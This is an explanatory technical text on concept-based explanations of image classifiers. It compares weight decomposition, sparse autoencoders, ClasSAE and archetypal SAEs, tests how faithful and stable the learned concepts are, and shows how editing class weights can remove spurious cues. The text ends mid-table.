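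$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \text{ active}} M_{i,k}$$

which is the share of the picture's active concepts that have a link to the class. In the toy picture, wheel, window and fur are all active. If "bus" has links to wheel and window, it scores 2/3, and a "dog" class with a link to fur alone scores 1/3. Fur has a code of 2, more than three times the code for wheels, but it counts no more than wheels do, because the score ignores how strongly a concept is active. Stępień and colleagues chose this rule so that one large code can't dominate the result.

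The training loss is the usual reconstruction error plus a term that raises the correct class's score relative to the others. The second term adjusts both the encoder and the matrix, so the dictionary changes to suit the classes. The entries of $M$ sum to a fixed total, equal to 40 classes per concept on average. Training determines how that total is distributed, so a specialised concept may link to one class and a general concept to many.

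ClasSAE combines sparse, non-negative codes with non-negative class coefficients. No contribution can be negative, so fur can count against the class "bus" only by raising the scores of other classes. ClasSAE also forms a new classifier from the coefficient matrix and the encoder, rather than explaining an existing head. The new classifier's score isn't a product of class weights with the original features.

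Stępień and colleagues tested three versions on ImageNet, which differ in how they make the codes sparse. For the ordinary SAEs in the table, they estimated a class matrix after training based on how often each concept was active in each class.

| Model | Variance explained | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, penalty | 89.9% | 76.0% |
| Ordinary SAE, largest codes per picture | 97.0% | 61.1% |
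| Ordinary SAE, largest codes per batch | 97.3% | 0.2% |
| ClasSAE, standard version | 93.4% | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE Hard | 91.0% | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE with a penalty | 86.4% | 79.9% |
| ClasSAE, shuffled class labels | 97.7% | 0.1% |

The best version of ClasSAE beats the best ordinary SAE by about four percentage points but reconstructs the embeddings less accurately. The 0.2% result probably reflects the scoring rule, not the dictionary. Codes that preserve 97.3% of the variance must still contain a lot of information about the classes, but a scoring rule that ignores activation strength may not use it. ClasSAE is trained for this rule, so the comparison favours it. A linear head on the same CLIP embeddings would be a more useful baseline, but Stępień and colleagues don't include one.

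The matrix describes the dictionary accurately. A second matrix, estimated from validation pictures, records which concepts are unusually common in which classes. The average cosine similarity between matching rows of the two matrices was 0.82 to 0.85 for ClasSAE, at most 0.56 for the ordinary SAEs, and 0.02 after training with shuffled labels.

ClasSAE still needs a long list of concepts to describe a class. It links each of its 16,384 concepts to 40 of the 1,000 classes, so each class is linked to about 655 concepts on average. This estimate is supported by a test that removes the concepts most closely tied to one class and compares the damage to that class's detector with the damage to detectors for other classes. With 20 concepts removed, the three versions of ClasSAE scored at most 0.08, while the SAE that keeps the largest codes per batch scored 0.45. With 600 removed, the ClasSAE versions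 scored between 0.47 and 0.52, and the other SAE scored 0.05.

The links also show which classes a concept is tied to, but not which part of an object it represents. In an example with DINOv3 features, one concept is linked only to "Siamese cat" and responds to the cat in a picture that also shows a dog. This helps locate the cat, but it doesn't show whether the concept stands for blue eyes, dark ears or the whole animal. There are over 16 times as many concepts as classes, so the decomposition could trivially make a class its own concept.

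The table sets the five approaches side by side.

| Approach | Needs | Explains | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decomposition with labelled concepts | Pictures with marked concepts, and a linear head | A class in general, in a few named terms | Evidence against the class, and anything without a label |
| NMF on features, as in CRAFT | Pictures of each class, and features that are never negative | The parts of those pictures and their effect on the score | Names, and concepts that the class's pictures don't show |
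| Sparse autoencoder | Many pictures, without labels | Single pictures, including evidence against a class | Names, a short description of the class, and a dictionary that stays the same when training is repeated |
| Encoding-decoding direction pairs | Pictures without labels, and the part of the network after the features | How to detect each concept, and what it adds to the features and the score | Names, and most of the places where a concept occurs |
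| ClasSAE | Pictures with class labels | Which concepts go with which classes | The existing head, the strength of each concept, negative evidence, and names for parts |

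## How can one tell whether the concepts are the ones the classifier uses?

Two methods can describe the same class with different concepts, and both descriptions may sound sensible. A description is faithful only if it matches what the network computes. Researchers have several tests for this, but wrong concepts can pass most of them.

### How much does the residual matter?

Zhou and colleagues measured the length of the residual relative to the class weight vector, which averaged about two thirds for ResNet-50. That length ignores how much pictures vary along the residual's direction. A better measure is how much the residual's contribution varies between pictures, relative to the variation in the whole score:

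$$\frac{r^\top \Sigma\, r}{w_k^\top \Sigma\, w_k}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

In the toy bus classifier, the weight vector is (1.8, 0.8, −0.5), and the residual, (0, 0, −0.5), is 25% as long as the weight vector. Suppose the features vary independently and the first two each have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the third feature's standard deviation is 0.1, the residual produces 0.3% of the variance in the bus score. If the third feature's standard deviation is 4, the residual produces 80%.

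As with SpLiCE, the fit also needs to be compared with the fit from the same number of random vectors. Computing the ratio for the difference between two classes' weights removes the effect of any vector that all classes share.

### Does the new head give the same answers?

Another test is to replace each class's weights with its sum of concepts, leaving out the residual, and measure accuracy. This tests the whole head at once, including the comparisons between classes. But two heads that are each right on 75% of pictures can disagree on half of them. An explanation of the original head should reproduce its mistakes too, so the share of pictures on which the two heads agree is more informative than accuracy.

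Even full agreement can be misleading, because concept scores can carry information that the concepts' names don't cover. It also helps to test a head made only of the residuals. If that head classifies almost as well as the original, the named concepts aren't necessary for most answers, however well they classify by themselves.

Some explanations come from fitting a new model to the classifier's answers on labelled pictures, rather than from the class weights, and the choice of pictures limits how well that model can match the classifier. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 with a new one, trained to copy the original's answers on other photographs. The new layer could use every feature, yet it reached only 63.7% accuracy on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k, two parts of Broden. So if an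 explanation built from Pascal labels matches 60% of the classifier's answers, most of the shortfall comes from the pictures rather than the concepts.

### What happens when a concept is removed?

If a classifier uses wheels to recognise buses, removing the wheels from the image should lower the bus score. Subtracting the largest contributions from the score, as in the test of EZPC, can't show whether the classifier uses the concepts, because any sum falls when its largest terms are subtracted.

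A stricter test removes the concept's direction from the feature vector and applies the original head to the result. The toy picture has the features (1, 0.5, 2) and a bus score of 1.2. Removing the wheel direction, (1, 0, 0), leaves (0, 0.5, 2) and a score of −0.6. The score falls by 1.8, although the weight decomposition attributed only 1.2 to wheels. It attributed the other 0.6 to windows, whose vector points partly in the wheel direction. Removing a direction can also create feature vectors that no picture produces, such as ones with negative values in a ResNet, and the head's scores for those may not matter.

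The most direct test is to change the picture and run the whole network again. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using generative models to make versions of a picture with and without a concept. If "wheel" is the right name for a concept, removing the wheels should lower both that concept's contribution and the bus score. The edit itself may leave traces that affect the score, so the test needs a control in which the same tool replaces something irrelevant, such as a patch of sky.

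### What can people judge?

Ratings by people, such as the preferences for heatmaps in the 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, show only that an explanation seems plausible.

A unit's name can be wrong even when the pictures seem to fit it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding the units that respond to a concept and finding the concept that describes a unit. In its example, three units respond to tigers, but one of them also responds to cars. Someone who searches for tiger units may name that one "tiger", a mistake they would avoid by looking at everything that activates it. If tigers activate the unit more strongly than cars, raters who see only the strongest examples will also miss the cars, so they should see weaker examples too.

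Zhang and colleagues also prove that some concepts have no exact direction. A linear detector with a threshold divides feature space with one flat boundary, so it can separate a concept from everything else only if no weighted average of the concept's examples equals a weighted average of the other examples, or a limit of such averages. If the features of wheels lie in the middle of the features of plates, clocks and round windows, no such detector can pick out wheels alone.

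Asking people to predict the classifier's answer seems more demanding. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 participants. Participants who saw concepts marked which ones were present in a photograph, and the interface used their marks to calculate explanation scores for four scene classes. The researchers used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give the classifier's answer. In the table, a prediction is correct if the class with the highest explanation score was the classifier's answer. Another group saw ten example photographs per class instead of concepts and chose a class directly.

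| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The differences between groups in correct predictions are small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points). The explanations reproduced the classifier's answer for every picture in the study, yet more than a third of the predictions were wrong because people missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there. Poor predictions by people therefore don't prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

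### Other labelled pictures, other concepts

A method with supplied concepts should give much the same explanation whichever set of labelled images it uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with three methods, not including the one by Zhou and colleagues. They explained the same ResNet-18 scene classifier once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

In one method, a sparse linear model predicts the classifier's answer from the objects that people marked in each picture. For a hockey arena, the top concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with pictures from ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with pictures from Pascal. For a corn field, "dog" had a large coefficient with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

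The researchers also labelled 123 units with Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues. About half got very different labels from the two collections (the main text gives 60 units and the supplement 69). One was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The researchers doubt that this is because the units have several meanings, since only 7 of the 69 passed the usual threshold for both labels. But a unit can't pass the threshold for a label that a collection lacks. Every unit labelled "bus" with Pascal and something else with ADE20k scored zero for "bus" on ADE20k, perhaps because the label there is "autobus". For two units, the labels counted as very different were "car" and "bus".

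The comparison of concept vectors matters most for weight decomposition. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear detectors for 32 concepts that were fairly common in both ADE20k and Pascal. The detectors worked well, scoring a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it 92.0% of the time on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. Yet the vectors learned from the two collections for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

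Two detectors can agree on almost every picture and still point in nearly perpendicular directions, if they differ mainly along a direction in which pictures hardly vary. Suppose the wheel vector is (1, 0, 0) from one collection and (0.1, 0, 0.995) from another, and the third feature is almost the same in every picture. Both vectors rank pictures by the first feature. But the bus weights, (1.8, 0.8, −0.5), have a dot product of 1.8 with the first vector and −0.32 with the second. If coefficients must be non-negative, wheels would dominate the bus class in one decomposition and be absent from the other.

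The covariance formula of Haufe and others finds what a concept adds to the features. It gives the direction (1, 0, 0) for both of these detectors, so contributing vectors may depend less on the choice of pictures than detecting vectors do.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the difference comes from what the pictures show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. Comparing detectors from two halves of the same collection would show how much of the disagreement remains when the contents match.

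### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network recognises toilets and then uses them to recognise bathrooms. If so, it should detect toilets at least as well as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear detector for each Broden concept on the features of an ImageNet ResNet-18. They measured average precision, adjusted as if all concepts and scene classes were equally rare. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. For the bird dataset CUB, the medians were 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

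They then ran Zhou and colleagues' method on ten random scene classes and looked at the five concepts with the largest coefficients in each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to detect than the class they explained, including all five for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen". The table shows three of the ten classes, with adjusted average precision in per cent.

| Class | Concepts |
|---|---|
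| Bathroom, 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Art gallery, 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| Water park, 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 |

These scores are good evidence that many names are unreliable. "Sculpture", for example, scored 0.7%, so it is very unlikely to describe its vector accurately. The scores are weaker evidence that the network doesn't use such concepts. Some detectors were trained on little more than ten positive pictures, so a low score may reflect a lack of examples. A class can also be easier to recognise than any of its parts, because several weak cues are more reliable together than alone. If five independent cues are each wrong 30% of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong only 16% of the time.

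### When two concepts always appear together

Pillows are small and usually lie on beds. A detector for pillows can therefore do well by looking for beds, and a simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose one feature measures beds and another measures pillows, each with some random error. Scale both concepts to a variance of 1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, and let $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ be the variances of the errors in the bed and pillow features. The linear pillow detector with the smallest squared error then has weights on the bed and pillow features in the proportion

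$$\rho\,\sigma_p^2 \;:\; 1 + \sigma_b^2 - \rho^2$$

The pillow detector's weight on beds is zero only if the two concepts are uncorrelated or the pillow feature is free of error. With a correlation of 0.9 and error variances of 0.1 for beds and 1 for pillows, the ratio of its weight on beds to its weight on pillows is 0.90 to 0.29, so the vector called "pillow" depends about three times as much on beds as on pillows. For the bed detector, the same ratio is 1.19 to 0.09, so it depends little on pillows. A detector depends most on correlated concepts when its own concept is hard to detect.

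The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and this can change which name a class gets. Suppose the bedroom class has a weight of 1 on the bed feature and 0.2 on the pillow feature. Approximating the class vector with "pillow" alone leaves a residual with 11.4% of its length, compared with 12.2% for "bed". A greedy search would therefore choose "pillow" to explain the bedroom class, although the class depends mostly on the bed feature.

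Pictures of beds without pillows would reduce the problem. Zhou and colleagues use hard negative mining to look for examples like these, but it can't find any if the collection has none. Learning the concepts without labels doesn't avoid this because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

### Does training again give the same dictionary?

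SAEs need no labelled concepts, but their training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on language models and changed only the seed. They paired the concepts of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the detecting vectors and once for the contributing vectors. They counted a concept as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

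The SAEs shared 42% of about 33,000 concepts for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% of 131,000 concepts for Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs increased the number of matched concepts only slowly. With nine SAEs for the small model, about 35% of the concepts in one had no counterpart in the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and a larger number of active concepts, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on the codes overlapped more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest codes.

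Concepts that appeared in only one SAE could still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well which texts would activate it. The concept matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to groups of letters inside longer words. A concept with a clear meaning may therefore not appear in another run.

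Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 vectors in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768 vectors. Adding these unmatched vectors to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had missed information.

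A larger dictionary may combine existing concepts as well as add missing ones. Six vectors are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then needs two active codes. With nine vectors, one for each combination, it needs only one, so a sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square". This is a milder form of the problem of having one concept per class.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. The second SAE broke a vector for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 original vectors from an average of 4 of its own 2,304 vectors, and explained 55% of the original vectors' variance. Many of the original vectors are thus partly combinations.

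### Are image models more stable?

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports similar instability in image models. Its stability score pairs the vectors of two dictionaries and averages their cosine similarities, which is more lenient than counting pairs above 0.7. The table gives results for 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, an image encoder. The two NMF variants also work with negative features.

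| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| SAE, largest codes | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE, learned thresholds | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts return and the other half are new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every concept returns in a rather different form. The distribution of similarities would distinguish the two cases.

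The instability may not affect all concepts equally. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) compares five SAEs trained with different seeds on SigLIP2, a model of images and text similar to CLIP. Stability was 0.16 across all 4,096 concepts, but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest average codes, which accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

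This is reassuring for concepts that occur in many pictures, but rare concepts can be important for classification. A concept that identifies one kind of butterfly has a low average code even if the classifier depends on it for that butterfly. Ranking concepts by their effect on class scores and then measuring the stability of the top ones would answer the question more directly.

A stable dictionary isn't necessarily right. In the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues, K-means changed least between subsets of the pictures on all three image classifiers they tested. On ResNet-50, its instability score was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.38 for PCA. But K-means describes each picture with a single concept, which is inadequate.

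### Tying the dictionary to the data

An archetypal SAE gains stability by limiting where its dictionary vectors can point. Each must be a weighted average of real feature vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Using all the data would be too slow, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues first reduce it to 32,000 cluster centres with K-means. With these centres as the rows of a matrix $B$, the rows of the dictionary are

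$$D = W B + \Lambda$$

Here each row of $W$ holds the averaging weights for one concept. The relaxed version adds $\Lambda$, a correction of limited length that lets a vector move slightly away from the averages. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but leaves $B$ fixed. In the table above, the relaxed version explains almost as much variance as the best ordinary SAE and is as stable as NMF.

Part of this stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary vector starts as one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order, and the correction starts at zero. Runs that use the same centres therefore begin with the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study, which found good matches between SAEs that had all started from the same seed. Rerunning K-means for each seed would be a harder test of stability.

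Fel, Lubana and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, which stability scores can't provide. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and gave each SAE as many vectors as there were kinds of object. They then checked whether some code was above a threshold exactly when a given object was present. The archetypal SAEs were right 94% to 96% of the time, and ordinary SAEs 80% to 83%. The ordinary SAEs' score is less impressive than it looks, because with 9 to 20 kinds of object and four in each picture, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time if every kind were equally common.

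### Comparing weight decomposition with sparse autoencoders

One benchmark in *Archetypal SAE* links SAEs directly to class weights. For each class weight vector, it finds the dictionary vector with the highest cosine similarity and averages these similarities over all classes. These are the results for the largest dictionaries, with about 32,000 vectors:

| Classifier | Ordinary SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
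|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.50 |

By a rough calculation, the best of 32,000 random vectors in ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with a class vector, so both kinds of SAE do better than chance. But approximating a class vector with a multiple of a single SAE vector would still leave a large residual, 78% as long as the class vector at a similarity of 0.62 and 95% as long at 0.31.

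Fel, Lubana and colleagues call this measure plausibility, but it favors the trivial solution of one concept per class. Suppose the class "bus" consists of five perpendicular concepts in equal amounts. A dictionary of exactly those five explains the class completely but scores only 0.45, while a dictionary with a vector for "bus" itself scores 1. Archetypal vectors may score well partly because an average over bus pictures resembles the bus weights. A better test of whether SAE concepts can explain class weights would be to fit each class with five dictionary vectors, excluding any that respond mainly to that class.

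A fair comparison of the two approaches would also have to separate the source of the concepts from the choice of what to decompose. If one approach does better, either could be the reason. The comparison needs all four combinations:

| | Labelled concepts | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the weights | Method of Zhou and colleagues | Fit class vectors with an SAE's vectors |
| Decompose the features | Fit each picture with labelled vectors | Ordinary SAE |

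All four should explain the same frozen classifier, with its class weights centred the same way. The dictionaries should have the same number of vectors and come from the same pictures, and each explanation should show the same number of terms. Otherwise an SAE with 380 active concepts per picture would be compared with five concepts per class. Random dictionaries of the same size would show how much of each result comes from the fitting alone, and repeating the runs with new seeds and new labelled pictures would show how much depends on chance.

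The test should measure something that neither approach optimises. One could edit photographs to remove a single object, such as the wheels of a bus, and use each explanation to predict how the gap between the "bus" and "tram" scores would change. The classifier's scores on the edited photographs would show which predictions were right.

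## Can a class be corrected by editing its concepts?

Suppose a classifier mistakes greenhouses for buses because the weight vector for "bus" contains too much "window". A weight decomposition suggests a simple repair: set the coefficient of "window" to zero and leave everything else alone. For a misleading concept $q_i$ with coefficient $s_i$, the edit is

$$w_k \;\to\; w_k - s_i \, q_i$$

This takes one subtraction and no training pictures. But concept vectors overlap, so it doesn't remove exactly the response to windows.

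### Taking "window" out of "bus"

The toy bus classifier's weights, (1.8, 0.8, −0.5), equal 1.2 × wheel + 1.0 × window plus a residual, where wheel = (1, 0, 0) and window = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the window term leaves (1.2, 0, −0.5). The class reading for windows, which is how much one unit of window adds to the bus score, falls from 1.72 to 0.72. It doesn't reach zero because the remaining wheel term points partly in the window direction. The reading for wheels also falls, from 1.8 to 1.2, although the coefficient of "wheel" hasn't changed.

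Two stronger edits bring the window reading to exactly zero. One projects the window direction out of the class vector by subtracting $(w_k \cdot q_i)\,q_i$. The other subtracts a multiple of the detecting vector for windows, (0, 1.25, 0), which is perpendicular to the wheel direction.

| Edit | New bus weights | Wheel reading | Window reading | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.8, 0.8, −0.5) | 1.8 | 1.72 | 0 |
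| Set the coefficient to zero | (1.2, 0, −0.5) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Project the direction out | (0.77, −0.58, −0.5) | 0.77 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Subtract the detecting vector | (1.8, −1.35, −0.5) | 1.8 | 0 | 2.15 |

Projection removes the whole response to windows but more than halves the response to wheels. Using the detecting vector leaves the response to wheels unchanged but requires the largest change to the weights, and anything else that adds to the second feature now greatly lowers the bus score. In a network with many more concepts than features, the other concepts usually span the whole feature space. When they do, no edit can change the response to one concept and preserve the responses to all the others.

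The effect of an edit also depends on the other classes' scores. A picture with one unit each of wheel and window has the features (1.6, 0.8, 0). The original classifier scores it 3.52 for "bus" and 2.40 for "truck", which has weights (1.3, 0.4, 0). Setting the window coefficient for "bus" to zero lowers the bus score to 1.92, so the classifier labels an ordinary bus a truck.

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) proposes fixing this by scaling up the remaining coefficients until their total is what it was before the edit. In the toy network, the wheel coefficient rises from 1.2 to 2.2 and the bus score returns to 3.52. But the window reading also rises back from 0.72 to 1.32, so the rescaling undoes more than half of the edit.

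It may be better to weaken a cue than to remove it completely. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, point out that the sea behind a seagull is useful evidence in natural photographs. Their method changes a single weight of the network, and they want the strength of any such correction to be adjustable. For a weight decomposition, that would mean subtracting only a fraction of $s_i q_i$.

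### What happened in real classifiers

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the edit in ten scenarios where an object's surroundings change between training and testing. In one, every training picture of a table also shows a dog, but no test picture of a table does. The researchers set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero, both in a pure bottleneck and in a hybrid, which adds a second linear predictor on all the features to make up for missing concepts.

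| Edit | Accuracy, concepts only | Accuracy, with the extra predictor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Coefficient set to zero | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Other coefficients also rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned on pictures like the test pictures | 85.9% | 86.1% |

The edit helps less in the hybrid, probably because the extra predictor still contains information about dogs. A weight decomposition with a large residual has the same weakness. Most of the improvement comes from the rescaling, which tends to raise the edited class's score whenever its other concepts are present, so some of the gain may come from favouring "table" in general.

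In the same paper, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers edited classifiers in nine similar scenarios. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and deleted those that made no sense to them, without seeing the effect on accuracy. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. People can evidently pick out bad concepts from a short list. The figures cover only the affected class, though, so they don't show whether other classes got worse.

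Oikarinen and colleagues did count the new errors their edits caused. They looked for a concept that was strongly active in a misclassified picture and important for the correct class, then raised its weight for that class and lowered it for the wrong one. Changing ten weights in their ImageNet model corrected the predictions for 38 validation pictures and introduced errors on 17 others, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Wong and colleagues found that many errors in a sparse head can each be corrected by setting one unit to zero, but a changed weight also applies to every other picture that contains the concept.

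Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, edited hundreds of ImageNet classes in a way that limits this damage. For each class, they multiplied every feature by its class weight and applied PCA to the resulting products across the class's training pictures. If $v_l$ is one of the perpendicular directions that PCA finds, and $\odot$ stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry, the class vector becomes

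$$w_k = \sum_l \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\, (v_l \odot w_k)$$

This weight decomposition has no residual, but each of its vectors belongs to a single class and has no name. One person spent about 13 hours reviewing ten components for each of the 1,000 classes and marked 337 components as misleading. A second person checked all 337 and agreed on 322, which came from 233 classes. Examples include bird feeders for "hummingbird" and graffiti for "freight car".

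The correction, SpuFix, compares a misleading component's contribution to a picture's score with the average contribution for the class and subtracts any excess. A picture of a bird feeder therefore loses the extra score, while a picture of a hummingbird in the open keeps its score.

To test SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the class. They measured how often the classifier gave a real picture of the class a higher probability for that class than it gave one of these pictures. SpuFix raised this figure from 63.0% to 76.3% for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels, while the model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For the large ConvNeXt, the figure rose only from 80.3% to 81.9%, with no loss of accuracy.

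The comparison favours the ResNet-50 because the components came from that network and the test pictures were among those with the highest values for those components. For other networks, Neuhaus and colleagues first had to find matching directions.

### When the cue and the object point the same way

Editing a class's weights can separate two concepts only if the earlier layers represent them in different directions. Suppose webbed feet add one vector to the features of a bird picture and water adds another. For water to have no effect on the class score, the class's weight vector has to be perpendicular to the water vector. If the feet and water vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, only 24% of the length of the feet vector lies outside the water direction. The weight vector would have to be about four times as long for feet to raise the score as much as before, which would also amplify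 irrelevant variation along the remaining direction. If the feet and water vectors are parallel, no weight vector can make the score depend on feet but not on water.

Concept vectors can also be similar because the concepts usually appear together in the labelled pictures, as beds and pillows do. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this for beards and neckties in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Adding the "necktie" vector inside an image generator can also add a moustache. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that when vectors are similar, a concept the classifier never used can look important. Someone editing the class might therefore delete the wrong concept.

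Erogullari and colleagues train the concept vectors with an added penalty that grows with the dot products between them. On CelebA and on artificial bird pictures, the vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with each concept from those without it nearly as well as without the penalty.

If the concept vectors are perpendicular, removing one concept from a class leaves the readings for the others unchanged, but it may not remove all of that concept's effect on the class score. In the toy network, the window vector could be changed to (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to wheels. Projecting it out of the "bus" weights gives (1.8, 0, −0.5) and leaves the wheel reading at 1.8. But windows in an image add (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the features, so each unit of window still raises the bus score by 1.08.

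### A watermark on cartons

Some cues are easier to isolate in an earlier layer. VGG16 recognises the ImageNet class "carton" partly by watermarks of Chinese characters, which appear on some training pictures. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) divided the activations of a middle layer into four subspaces, which are mutually perpendicular sets of directions. They chose the subspaces based on their contribution to the carton score, and one subspace responded mainly to the watermarks.

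The contribution of subspace $j$ is

$$R_j = (U_j^\top a) \cdot (U_j^\top c)$$

where $a$ now holds the middle layer's activations, the columns of $U_j$ are the directions of the subspace, and $c$ describes how the score responds to each activation. In a last layer, $c$ could simply be the class weight vector, and subtracting $R_j$ from the score would be the same as projecting the subspace out of the weights. In a middle layer, $c$ changes from picture to picture, so no fixed change to the class weights has the same effect.

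When the watermark subspace contributed more to the carton score than its average for carton pictures, Chormai and colleagues subtracted the excess. They tested this on cartons and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Pasting watermarks onto a quarter of the non-carton pictures lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The subtraction recovered 3.6 percentage points of the loss, more than the same correction did with any of the other three subspaces.

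Retraining the last layer on watermarked pictures recovered 4.8 points. That required making such pictures and deciding how many to include, whereas the subtraction only needed someone to recognise the watermark in a few examples. However, the test favours the subtraction, because the researchers pasted watermarks only onto pictures that weren't cartons, and lowering the carton score can't cause an error on any of those.

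### Following concepts from layer to layer

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for misleading cues throughout a vision transformer. Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes the vector of each patch separately. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to imitate this network. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input of the MLP and predicts the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, the concepts found in one layer also help to predict the MLP outputs of later layers:

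$$z^l = \phi(E^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{m \le l} D^{m \to l} z^m$$

Here $x^l$ is the input of the MLP in layer $l$, $z^l$ holds the codes, $\phi$ sets small codes to zero, and $\hat{y}^l$ is the predicted output. Each column of $D^{m \to l}$ is what a concept in layer $m$ adds to $\hat{y}^l$, and each row of $E^l$ is what a concept in layer $l$ responds to. Multiplying what an early concept adds by what a later concept responds to gives the strength of the connection between them. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of concepts a concept circuit.

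These raw strengths are misleading because two concepts can have a strong connection by accident, even if they never occur in the same picture. This happens because every layer adds its output to the same running sum of vectors, and each layer has 6,144 concepts, far more than can be perpendicular to one another. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues multiply each strength by how often both concepts are active together. A connection of strength 2 between concepts that coincide 1% of the time then counts as 0.02, while one of strength 0.5 between concepts that coincide 30% of the time counts as 0.15. The correction depends on which pictures are used to measure these frequencies, although Chen and colleagues describe the circuit as independent of the input.

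A test of the circuits on 50 ImageNet classes replaced the codes of each class's ten most strongly connected concepts with their averages. The table shows accuracy for different ways of choosing the ten concepts.

| Model | No removal | Random concepts | Raw strength | Frequency alone | Strength × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
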